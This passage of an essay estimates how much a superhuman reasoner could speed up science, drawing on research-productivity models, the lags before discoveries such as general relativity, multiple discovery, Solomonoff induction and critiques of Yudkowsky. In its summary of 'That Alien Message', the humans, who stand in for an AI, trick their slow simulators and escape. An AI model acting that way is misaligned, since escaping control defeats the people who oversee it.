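The left side is the growth rate of technology, A is its current level, and I is the amount of research going on. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and λ describes how much it helps to add researchers working at the same time. N researchers together contribute N to the power λ times as much as one. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. The further λ falls below 1, the more researchers duplicate each other's work.

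At λ = 0.5, a million copies count as a thousand researchers working without duplication. At λ = 0.2, they count as only 16.

Published estimates cover both values. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, with higher values where the studies measured research by the labour that went into it. It also found some evidence of publication bias. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85. Across that range, a million copies would count as anything from 4 to 126,000.

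The data may not even support a range this wide. Erdil and colleagues report that researchers often cannot statistically rule out λ = 0, which would mean, implausibly, that extra research makes no difference. The estimates are this uncertain because economists don't know which research to count. Advances in one field also depend on neighbouring fields and better equipment, and patent counts change when patent law does.

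Even so, this uncertainty may matter little for the speedup. Suppose the million copies think at human speed and cannot shorten the waiting, so that k is N to the power λ. If p is 0.5, S is 1.9 at λ = 0.2 and 2.0 at λ = 0.5. If p is 0.9, S is 6.4 at the lower λ and 9.9 at the higher. The higher λ makes the effective workforce 63 times as large, but the speedup less than twice as large. The calculation may also count some delays twice. Economists estimate λ from how whole fields responded to more research, so a low value may partly reflect the waiting that the formula already includes.

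Past estimates of λ might be too low for AI. Human researchers have to explain their ideas to each other and spend years learning their subjects, whereas AI copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their work. Kasparov's chess win against the World team is also weaker evidence against large groups than it first appears, because he was apparently reading the team's online discussions during the game, according to a footnote in Yudkowsky.

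But λ could also overstate the productivity of a huge workforce, because in the equation enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers work on it with today's tools, they will not double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

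Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Better tools for dividing and combining work, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise the limit. Trammell thinks these tools usually improved fast enough in the past that a shortage of researchers slowed progress more than the limit did. A sudden million-fold increase in researchers could change that, but nobody has measured the limit. To measure it, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and observing when extra agents stop helping.

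Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If so, a forecaster imagining a million copies of one brilliant physicist in 1900 needs to consider how differently the copies would think, as well as their number.

### Research as a set of tasks

Dividing research into thinking and waiting is a simplification. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides it into many tasks and averages their outputs in a way that gives the slowest tasks the most weight, with a parameter θ that sets how much more they get. Suppose two equally important tasks both start at a speed of 1 and one becomes infinitely fast. With an ordinary average (θ = 1), the overall speed becomes infinite too. With a harmonic mean (θ = −1), it rises only to 2.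 In the limit as θ falls towards minus infinity, only the slowest task counts, and the overall speed stays at 1.

Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it as efficiently as possible. Let s be the share of the budget that goes on tasks machines perform. If the machines become k times more productive, then progress speeds up by

S = (1 − s + s/k^b)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

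As θ goes to minus infinity, b goes to 1, and this expression becomes the speedup formula with p = s and m = 1. The simpler formula is therefore the extreme case in which every discovery needs the different kinds of work in fixed proportions.

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of spending on research and development, so Jones sets s at one-third. With θ = −1, infinitely productive machines would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, because the rest depend on things like microscopes and buildings, the factor would be 1.44.

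For the same one-third share, the simpler formula gives a maximum of 1.5, and Jones's 2.25 is 1.5 times 1.5. Research gains the first factor because the tasks done by machines no longer hold it back, and the second because the laboratory can spend the saved money on the remaining tasks. Saved time is less flexible than saved money, since a physicist who finishes a theory early still has to wait for an eclipse to test it.

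These ceilings are low mainly because people still do all the tasks they do now, at their usual pace. A reasoner who replaced the physicists of 1900 would take over many of those tasks. Jones finds that if infinitely productive AI did a quarter of the human tasks, progress could be at most 4 times faster. If it did 90 per cent, the limit would be 225 times. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over roughly half of the human tasks, however clever it is. With 60 per cent of the tasks automated, machines must become about 100 times more productive to give that speedup, and with 80 per cent, only about ten times.

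Jones applies this to Amodei's millions of AI geniuses. If computers cannot do more than half of what human researchers now do, the geniuses will not bring a tenfold speedup. Tadepalli's model of AI research has a similar ceiling. With Tadepalli's preferred estimate of how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research capacity about sixfold. Unlimited AI labour on 90 per cent of the tasks would raise it about 370-fold.

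These results depend heavily on the strength of the bottlenecks. In Jones's example with 90 per cent of the human tasks automated, the remaining tasks accounted for one-fifteenth of the original budget. The simpler formula would set the ceiling at 15, and Jones's ceiling of 225 is the square of that. To justify θ = −1, Jones cites a study co-written with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median estimate for θ of about −1. But that study compared teams of different people, so its result may not apply to machines.

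Jones also argues that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced dramatically faster. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because economists without computers would never have spent a lifetime on that calculation and would have asked questions that needed less arithmetic. The budget shares are also a poor substitute for p, since waiting for an eclipse can take years and cost almost nothing.

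AI companies now provide some direct evidence on how strict the bottlenecks are. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at the AI evaluation group METR, considers what this implies if programming used to take half of a researcher's time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant programming could at most double code output, because researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work. Code output rose eightfold, so researchers must have changed how they work and used much more code for each piece of research.

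Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, each researcher now achieves about 2.8 times as much. The result is about the same whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work, but it depends on the guess that programming took half of researchers' time, and on the new code being about as useful as the old. AI tends to write longer programs, and people use it to write some they wouldn't have bothered with before. If the new code is 1.8 times as wordy and AI helps less with the most important programs, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5.

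The overall pace of AI research rises less than this because labour is only part of what research needs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also notes. Kwa uses another researcher's estimate of how much research depends on computing power to convert the 2.8 into an overall speedup of about 1.8.

Still, a gain of 2.8 per researcher exceeds the ceiling of 2 that the speedup formula gives for p = 0.5 and m = 1. A ceiling based on how people used to divide their time can be too low, because they reorganise their work once part of it takes much less time. A reasoner in 1900 with nearly unlimited time to think would probably not have run the same experiments in the same order as the physicists did.

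## How long discoveries waited after their evidence was available

The most direct way to estimate how much time better reasoning could have saved is to list the evidence a discovery needed, find out when the last item became available, and count the years until somebody made the discovery. This is the *lag*. A reasoner who needs the same evidence as everyone else can save at most the lag, because before then some of the evidence was missing. A lag of fifty years suggests that people were slow to understand what they had. If the lag was only a few months, they had probably been waiting for a measurement or an instrument.

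The hard part of measuring how long a discovery waited is deciding what it needed. For general relativity, the wait ranges from six to fifty years, depending on what counts as necessary.

### General relativity

Einstein presented the final equations to the Prussian Academy on 25 November 1915. By then physicists, astronomers and mathematicians had produced the following things that he might have needed:

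| Possible ingredient | Date | Years before the final theory |
|---|---|---|
| Urbain Le Verrier's report of an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit | 1859 | 56 |
| James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity, magnetism and light | 1865 | 50 |
| Simon Newcomb's corrected figure for Mercury | 1882 | 33 |
| Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the ether | 1887 | 28 |
| Loránd Eötvös's first tests of gravity on different materials | 1889 | 26 |
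| Tensor calculus in usable form | 1900 | 15 |
| Special relativity | 1905 | 10 |
| Hermann Minkowski's geometry of space-time | 1908 | 7 |
| Eötvös's more precise tests | 1909 | 6 |

Published accounts don't always agree on these dates. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that uses general relativity as a case study, dates the Mercury anomaly to 1845. But Le Verrier announced the anomaly in 1859, and in 1845 he was still working with an earlier theory of the planet's orbit. He put the unexplained drift in the orbit at 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newcomb raised this to 43, the figure that general relativity later gave. Anyone with only Le Verrier's figure would have found that general relativity's prediction differed from it by about five arcseconds a century.

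Einstein's general relativity takes as a principle that gravity accelerates all materials equally. Eötvös tested this in 1889 and found no difference to about one part in 20 million, and by 1909 his group had tested it to a few parts in a billion. The theory also uses tensor calculus, the mathematics of curved spaces. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita set it out in a long paper in 1900, building on work that went back to Bernhard Riemann in 1854.

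The lag for general relativity is ten years if the better reasoner has to wait for people to supply special relativity, and seven if it also needs Minkowski's space-time. But a better reasoner might have worked out both, along with the mathematics, and would then have had to wait only for the observations. Eötvös's first tests were the last of these, apart from his later refinements, so the lag would be 26 years.

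Even that may be too short, because Einstein made little use of some of this evidence. He recalled that he had not seriously doubted that gravity acts equally on all materials, and thought he had learned of Eötvös's experiments only later. Near the end of his life he also told a visitor that two older results had been enough to lead him to special relativity: the apparent shift of the stars caused by the Earth's motion, known since the 1720s, and Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurement of the speed of light in moving water. If he remembered correctly, Maxwell's theory was the last thing he needed, and the lag is fifty years. This figure is less reliable than the other two, because Einstein was recalling events from decades earlier and had grown up among physicists who took the failure of the ether experiments for granted.

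The choice of lag makes a large difference to the speedup. If we count from Le Verrier in 1859, a lag of 26 years out of 56 gives a thinking share of about 0.46, so a reasoner who could not hurry the observations would have been at most 1.9 times faster. A lag of 50 years raises the thinking share to 0.89 and the limit to about 9.

No observation made after 1905 was essential to general relativity, so Einstein had nearly all of the next ten years to think, though he did not spend all of them on gravity. He first connected gravity with acceleration in 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, and then published nothing more on gravity until 1911. In 1912 he asked the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for help. According to Zahavy, the two identified the right measure of curvature and derived from it a quantity nearly identical to the one in the final equations. They dropped it because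 they wrongly concluded that it did not reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. Einstein published an inferior set of equations in 1913 and defended them until the summer of 1915.

That error delayed Einstein by more than two years, and avoiding it would have required no new evidence. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly have found such a mistake and derived the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts it could have come up with the assumptions.

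### Sunspots, falling bodies and transistors

Some discoveries were made almost as soon as the evidence was available. A Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the telescope in October 1608. *Simultaneous Invention* quotes a 1922 list of simultaneous discoveries by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, according to which four people in four countries independently discovered sunspots in 1611. That date is slightly late for Thomas Harriot in England, who drew spots in December 1610, but the lag was still only two or three years. Faster thinking in 1600 would not have helped much unless the thinker had also invented the telescope or had access to records from China, where observers had been noting large spots with the naked eye for more than 1,500 years.

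The law of falling bodies is at the other extreme, with a lag of about 1,900 years. Around 1604 Galileo worked out that the distance a body falls grows with the square of the time. The experiment he later described used a grooved wooden ramp, a bronze ball and a water clock, all of which a wealthy Greek could have obtained in 300 BC. The Technium's *Anachronistic Science*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, argues that Aristotle could have done simple experiments of this kind and measured thousands of things with the tools he had, and that he lacked only the mindset.

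The lag of 1,900 years overstates how long people spent thinking about the problem. Few people thought it worth measuring how things fall, and those who did had no good way to describe a speed that changes from moment to moment until scholars in Oxford and Paris developed one in the fourteenth century. A reasoner who was faster than Aristotle but shared his idea of what an explanation should look like might have produced more Aristotelian physics instead of correcting it.

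The idea for the transistor came before anyone could build one. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a solid device for amplifying electrical signals. He almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the day. Bell Labs built the first working transistor only in December 1947, after engineers had learned to purify germanium and silicon during wartime work on radar. By the lag method, a better thinker would have saved almost no time here. A thinker who could also direct industry might have ordered the purification twenty years earlier, but would first have had to work out that impurities were the problem.

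### How often people make the same discovery twice

If the missing ingredient determines when a discovery is made, several people should make the discovery soon after that ingredient arrives. Such *multiple discovery*, in which two or more people independently make the same finding at about the same time, often happens. Ogburn and Thomas collected some 150 cases in 1922. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports that the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 by 1961, and that Merton had noted that people had independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

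Lists like these show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of almost 2,000 American scientists, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, researchers would eventually be beaten to the result in about 2.5 per cent of projects. Structural biology provides better data, because researchers deposit nearly every protein structure they solve in a shared database before they publish it. More than one team had worked independently on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. Only about 0.02 per cent of successful US patent applications were involved in formal disputes over who had invented something first.

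Potter checked about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically important, to see whether anyone else had also worked on them. In 105 cases, somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent of the total, somebody else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The proportion was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and showed no clear trend over time.

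These figures are compatible, because important problems attract more people. The proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Potter also counted generously, treating the transistor as a multiple because of Lilienfeld's patent and accepting failed attempts if the idea behind them was sound. It is often hard to tell whether two inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock patented a process for vulcanising rubber in Britain, but he apparently began work on it after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

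Clancy uses the rates to estimate how long a discovery would have waited if its discoverer had given up. If the chance that someone else publishes an ordinary idea is a constant 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, which Clancy suggests for an important idea, that chance falls to 12 per cent. The median wait would be 23 to 34 years for ordinary ideas and about six and a half years for important ones.

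Data on the time gaps between co-discoverers is scarcer. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a study of patent priority disputes in which the two parties had working models within six months of each other in 45 per cent of cases and within a year in 70 per cent. But disputes arise mainly when two people apply at about the same time, so such a sample will contain few long gaps.

Publication shortens the gaps in science too, because people usually stop working on a problem when they hear that somebody has solved it. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote that he dropped a set of questions once he saw other authors taking the same line. A gap of one year between two discoverers may therefore leave out people who were five years behind and stopped before publishing. The reported dates can also hide long gaps. Charles Darwin's and Alfred Russel Wallace's papers on natural selection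 were read at the same meeting in July 1858, but Darwin had thought of the idea twenty years before.

Wars partly solve this problem because they stop people from hearing about each other's work. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each derived a formula needed to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. All six had started from the discovery of fission at the end of 1938 and knew that the question mattered. Under those conditions, several teams were almost certain to reach the same idea within a few years.

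Mathematicians separated by the Cold War often did not repeat each other's work. Clancy quotes Persi Diaconis, an American mathematician who had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. When the Soviet Union opened up, he found that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems. The Americans had not been waiting for any experiment. The Soviet school grew up around a few exceptional people, especially Andrei Kolmogorov, who chose different questions.

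### What a coincidence in time can prove

Kelly concludes from multiple discovery that technological progress is inevitable, and that once the supporting technology exists, the next step emerges "as if on cue". If this also held for better reasoners, even they could not have made the same discoveries much sooner. But multiple discovery among humans cannot establish that, because the people involved all have roughly the same abilities.

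When several scientists make the same discovery at nearly the same time, the historical record doesn't show whether the latest evidence was logically necessary or whether a better reasoner could have done without it. Suppose ten clues point to a theory, a new one turns up every five years, and good scientists see the answer once they have eight. Around year forty, several of them publish within months of each other, and historians say the eighth clue made the discovery possible. A reasoner who needed only four clues would have published in year twenty.

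The last ingredient of a discovery can be an idea rather than evidence. Darwin and Wallace both said that they got the idea of natural selection from Thomas Malthus's essay on human population, published in 1798. Malthus argued that populations tend to outgrow their food, which drew both men's attention to the struggle for survival. He gave them no observations about the origin of species, and a better reasoner might have thought of natural selection without reading him.

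Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about calling discoveries "inevitable" than many people who cite his work. He noted that historians know which scientists made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Discoveries are therefore inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. If fewer people had worked on a problem, the solution might not have come for a long time.

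The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled several lists into 1,546 cases of multiple discovery and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The proportions fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by rare and independent chance events. With an average of one discoverer per available discovery, this distribution implies that two or more people make 26 per cent of the discoveries, one person makes 37 per cent, and nobody makes the other 37 per cent. Many discoveries can therefore be made more than once even while many others are missed. Nobody knows how many were missed, because simulations with different assumptions reproduce the same numbers of doubles and triples but give different numbers of misses.

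Merton also suggested that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would between them have made the same discoveries eventually. Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in thirty multiples in Simonton's data, meaning that other people reached the same thirty results at around the same time. This doesn't show that great ability brings more discoveries but not earlier ones. If Kelvin had been thirty years ahead of everyone on some question and had published, the others would have read his paper, and the case would not appear in a list of multiples.

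### Discoveries that came early and inventions that came late

The best evidence about whether a discovery could have come earlier is from people who made it long before anyone else and had no influence on those who made it later. In 1781, for example, Henry Cavendish found that the electric current through a conductor is proportional to what we now call the voltage. Georg Ohm published the same law in 1827. Ohm had a steady source of current and a magnetic needle to measure it with, and both relied on discoveries made after 1799. Anyone applying the lag method to Ohm's law would naturally list them as necessary equipment. Cavendish used neither. He worked with charged glass jars and tubes of salt water, and estimated the current from the strength of the shock he felt. He never published the result, and physicists learned of it only when Maxwell edited his papers in 1879.

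Cavendish, a very able experimenter, made this discovery 46 years early, without the prerequisites that seemed to determine its date. This is only one case, and his way of measuring was so crude that his contemporaries might not have believed him. But it shows that a discovery may not need everything its eventual discoverer used.

Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837, about a century before anyone built a comparable machine. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Neither man's work had much effect at the time, because Babbage never completed the machine and the few biologists who read Mendel did not see why his results mattered. Merton thought multiple discovery is useful because other scientists are more likely to notice a finding that several people report. A lone AI decades ahead of its colleagues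 might make discoveries much sooner without speeding up science as much.

General relativity may also have been early. Some people guess that without Einstein physicists would not have found it until the 1970s, but this seems to be little more than hearsay. David Hilbert submitted closely related equations five days before Einstein presented the final ones, but his work was not independent because he had started from Einstein's idea that gravity is the curvature of space-time. Before 1913 hardly anyone else was pursuing that idea, and Max Planck advised Einstein not to bother with gravity. Clancy argues that progress is most fragile for ideas like this one, whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them. Potter is less worried because his list includes inventions whose importance nobody saw at the time, and it is still common in the list for several people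 to have invented the same thing independently. But he did not check whether this was as common for those inventions as for the others.

Many inventions seem to have come late, but it is hard to verify that they could have been made much earlier. The modern bicycle, with two equal wheels and a chain, appeared in 1885, sixty years after the first public steam railway, but the true lag may have been only a few years. Manufacturers had only recently learned to produce light steel tubing, ball bearings and precise roller chains cheaply, and without them a bicycle was heavy and unpleasant to ride.

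Mathematics offers clearer examples. In 1899 Frank Morley discovered that if you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the two dividing lines nearest each side meet at a corner of an equilateral triangle. Euclid's readers already had everything needed to prove this, so the lag is over 2,000 years, but nobody needed the result. Danny Hillis built a computer from Tinkertoy, a children's construction set. According to The Technium, the ancient Greeks could have built it too but would have had no use for it. An AI with spare reasoning capacity could make many such long-delayed discoveries, but some would have been delayed only because so few people wanted them.

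Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that important inventions that really had only one inventor often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. The lag between available evidence and discovery has no clear meaning for an accidental discovery, because the equipment existed but nobody had a reason to run the one experiment that would have produced the evidence. More thought would have brought the discovery sooner only if it had led someone to try that experiment.

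### Hindsight

Anyone who estimates how long a discovery waited already knows the answer, which makes the evidence look more obvious than it was. In 1859, the drift in Mercury's orbit did not look like a failure of Newton's theory. Thirteen years earlier, Le Verrier had explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by predicting an unseen planet, and astronomers had found Neptune very close to where he predicted. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's drift, and before the end of 1859 an amateur astronomer had reported seeing it. A careful reasoner with the evidence available in 1860 should probably have put most of its confidence in Vulcan.

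Mercury was one of several anomalies. By the end of the nineteenth century, Newcomb had also found discrepancies in the motions of Venus and Mars, and the Moon was straying from its predicted position. The Moon seemed to stray because astronomers measured time by the Earth's rotation, which is slightly uneven, and not because the theory of gravity was wrong. We count Mercury as evidence for general relativity and leave out the Moon because we now know which anomaly mattered.

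Some of the evidence was wrong. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann measured how electric and magnetic fields deflect fast-moving electrons, and reported that his results contradicted special relativity. Einstein doubted the experiment, and later measurements supported him. Leaving Kaufmann's result out of a list of the evidence from 1906 makes the problem easier than the one physicists faced, because they also had to decide which experiments to trust.

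Knowing that a problem has a solution also makes it easier to solve. Kelly estimates, not very seriously, that "knowing that it can work" is worth at least 100 IQ points. In 1912, Einstein did not know that there was a neat theory of gravity to find. After 1915, he spent most of his remaining forty years looking unsuccessfully for one that would also cover electromagnetism. If he had succeeded, historians would now point to the clues that were available in 1920.

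In Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Incandescence*, aliens with no astronomy and no machines discover general relativity. They live inside a rock orbiting a black hole, where Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ so much that simple experiments can tell them apart. Hindsight helped Egan make this plausible. He could do the detailed calculations because he already knew the theory he wanted the aliens to find.

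A fairer test would start with the anomalies scientists listed at the time, before anyone knew which would matter, and follow all of them forward, including false leads and problems that led to no discovery. It would still miss some lags, because a lag can be measured only after someone makes the discovery. If the physics literature of 1900 contained enough evidence for a theory that nobody has thought of yet, that theory has already waited more than 125 years, but historians can't include it in their samples.

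## How much a better reasoner could infer from the same evidence

The date of a discovery shows how much evidence people had when they succeeded, but they may have needed far less. Yudkowsky argued in a series of essays in 2008 that people usually have far more evidence than they need. His main example is general relativity, a law of gravity that Einstein found using hardly any data about gravity.

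In *Einstein's Speed*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains how this was possible. Nobody shut in a room can measure the room's absolute speed, so Einstein decided that the laws of physics should not depend on absolute speed. He then applied the same requirement to acceleration. He looked for the simplest law of gravity that met this requirement, agreed with special relativity, and conserved energy and momentum. The known laws of physics were evidence about what physical laws are like in general, so Einstein could ignore most of the equations that someone who looked only at planetary orbits would have had to consider.

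Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary Earth where physicists explain each anomaly with a separate correction, one for Mercury's orbit and another for clocks that run fast at high altitude. Decades later, someone unifies the corrections into Einstein's equations, and everyone agrees that no reasoner could have found the equations from Mercury's orbit alone. They would be wrong to assume that the discovery required all the evidence they had used.

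Yudkowsky's essay makes Einstein's work sound tidier than it was. He writes that Einstein used Mercury only to check the finished theory, and made no mistakes that he needed new evidence to correct. But *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) recounts that in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used a draft of the theory to calculate the drift in Mercury's orbit. They first got 1,821 arcseconds a century, because they had the Sun's mass wrong by a factor of ten. The corrected figure was 18, which *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) compares with the 43 that needed explaining. Einstein kept quiet about the result and did not abandon the theory.

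Einstein also checked whether the draft equations held in a rotating frame of reference, made a sign error, and got the answer he wanted. He redid the calculation in September 1915, found that the equations failed, and suspected that the same fault had spoiled the Mercury figure. Yudkowsky is right that no new observation corrected Einstein. But a reasoner who made no algebra mistakes would have found the fault in 1913, without being any better at guessing the laws of nature.

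### Four million bits

Yudkowsky made the general argument in a short story, *That Alien Message*. It is set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Once a second, a star somewhere in the galaxy brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256, so each change carries one bit. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about 49 days.

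People soon notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 that resemble their neighbours, and that the pattern nearly repeats every 16,384 bits. The message is therefore a grid, 512 groups wide and 256 high, like a picture. After years of work, two theories remain: the grid shows either objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, the physicists show the first 32 rows to students who have never seen the rest, and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

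A second grid arrives ten years after the first and is strong evidence against the automaton hypothesis. A third shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. The senders turn out to be slow, not very bright beings who are running Earth as a simulation. The humans eventually trick them and escape, which takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

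In this story, the humans represent the AI and the senders represent us. The humans think about 60 billion times faster than the senders, so the ten years they spend studying between grids last about five thousandths of a second for the senders. The story is therefore mainly about what a civilisation could do with an enormous amount of thinking time for each new piece of data.

Readers objected that the humans already had centuries of mathematics and physics, and had spent their lives among solid objects. The objection weakens the story as an argument about an AI that has seen only a few frames of video. It matters less for an AI that has read the scientific literature, or for an imagined thinker in 1900 with a good library.

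Readers of *That Alien Message* have also tried small versions of the puzzle. In June 2022, one of them posted a file of unexplained data and gave the others two weeks to work out what had produced it, which they did in two days. The numbers in the file came from repeatedly applying a short rule that replaced two numbers x and y with xy + 1, x − y and y − x. The organiser admitted that the contest was too easy, because the numbers were in a standard format and the file included every step of the calculation.

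In another such challenge, a solver worked out from the raw bits that the file was a photograph, how its colour filter was arranged, and how the setter had added noise. But he could not use the shape of the object in the photograph, a crystal of bismuth. In both challenges, the solvers found hidden structure quickly, helped by knowing how people store numbers and images. They did not have to discover an unknown law of nature in either one.

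### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, but argues that the limit is much higher than people assume. One more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

Suppose that every surviving hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that those predicting a 1 hold a share q of the probability. The bit is a 1 with probability q, which eliminates the other 1 − q, and a 0 with probability 1 − q, which eliminates q. On average, the share eliminated is 2q(1 − q), which is highest, at one half, when the probability is evenly split. If hypotheses with 99 per cent of the probability predict the same next bit, that bit will eliminate only about 2 per cent on average.

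If every bit ruled out half of the remaining hypotheses, 4,194,304 bits could identify one hypothesis among 2^4,194,304, a number with more than a million digits. Real data narrows the hypotheses much less. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so most of them add little information, and no pixel helps answer a question unrelated to the picture.

*Solomonoff induction*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is an idealised method of prediction that uses all the information in the data. It considers every computer program that outputs a string of bits. Each program gets a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Since short programs correspond to simple theories, this weighting is an exact version of Occam's razor. The method then discards every program whose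 output doesn't match the data so far, and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. If some program produces the data, the total error of the predictions stays below a limit set by that program's length, however long the data continues.

Solomonoff induction shows how much could be inferred from the data, but no computer can carry it out. There are infinitely many programs to run, some run forever without producing the next bit, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. Yudkowsky himself would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently. The gap between human physicists and the Solomonoff limit shows that there is room for improvement, but not how much of it a real reasoner could use.

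Better use of data can also save less time than one might expect. Suppose one reasoner eliminates half of the remaining candidates with each observation, and another eliminates only a quarter. To get from a billion candidates to one, the first needs about 30 observations and the second about 72. That is a factor of 2.4, and it would be the same for a trillion candidates. If each observation takes equally long, the waiting time falls by this factor, so m = 2.4 in the speedup formula. To save much more, a reasoner must learn many times as much from each observation, or find the answer in observations that people have already made.

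### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's boldest claim in the story is that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It might guess the theory from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a detailed reply.

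The reply interprets the claim as stronger than its wording. On this reading, three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and one frame and some grass would make general relativity fairly probable. The reply grants that the AI can decode the image file, makes no mathematical errors and learns a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the AI could infer that it is a solid object in three dimensions, because points near its middle move further across the picture than points near its edge. Three frames could reveal acceleration. Later frames add very little, because the AI could predict almost everything in the 21st frame of a falling apple from the first 20.

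To find Newton's law, the AI would have to see how gravity depends on mass and distance. But two apples of different mass fall at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against an attraction between masses. Nearly all the pull on them comes from the Earth, and it changes by only about three parts in ten million between the top and bottom of a scene one metre high. That change is too small to distinguish an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law in any webcam footage.

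To show how weak the attraction between apples is, titotal considers two that weigh 0.1 kg each and are half a metre apart. Newton's law gives a force of

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. This is more than ten times the figure in the post, which apparently leaves out the division. In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), not 0.1 as in the post. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 1.2 days instead of five.

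The conclusion still holds by a wide margin after the correction. At 30 frames a second, the first and third frames are a fifteenth of a second apart. In that time, each apple moves towards the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes an apple about seven billion times harder than the other apple pulls it. Averaging over many videos would not solve this, because the apples affect the flow of air between them, which might push them together every time. When Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in 1798, he used lead balls of about 160 kg and a delicate balance, and shut the apparatus away from draughts, conditions that an ordinary video would not capture by chance.

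Simpler theories than Newton's also explain the frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, things might just accelerate downwards, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory requires an unseen body more than 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres away. General relativity is even harder to infer, because its corrections to gravity at the Earth's surface are only about one part in a billion. Astronomers needed long, precise records of Mercury's orbit to detect the difference between the two theories. The post gives this discrepancy as 38 arcseconds a century, which was Le Verrier's early figure; the correct figure is 43.

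In the post, titotal shows pictures of an apple and some grass and asks readers how an AI might derive physics from them. At the end, titotal reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently derived either theory from these pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

The accelerating spaceship partly supports Yudkowsky's claim, however. Einstein's path to general relativity began with the idea that someone in a closed room could not tell gravity from acceleration. This idea predicts that apples of different mass will fall together. A reasoner who thought about the frames for long enough might therefore come up with Einstein's principle, and perhaps his equations. But it would have no reason to think these ideas more likely than a constant downward acceleration.

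### Short programs and the rules that link physics to pixels

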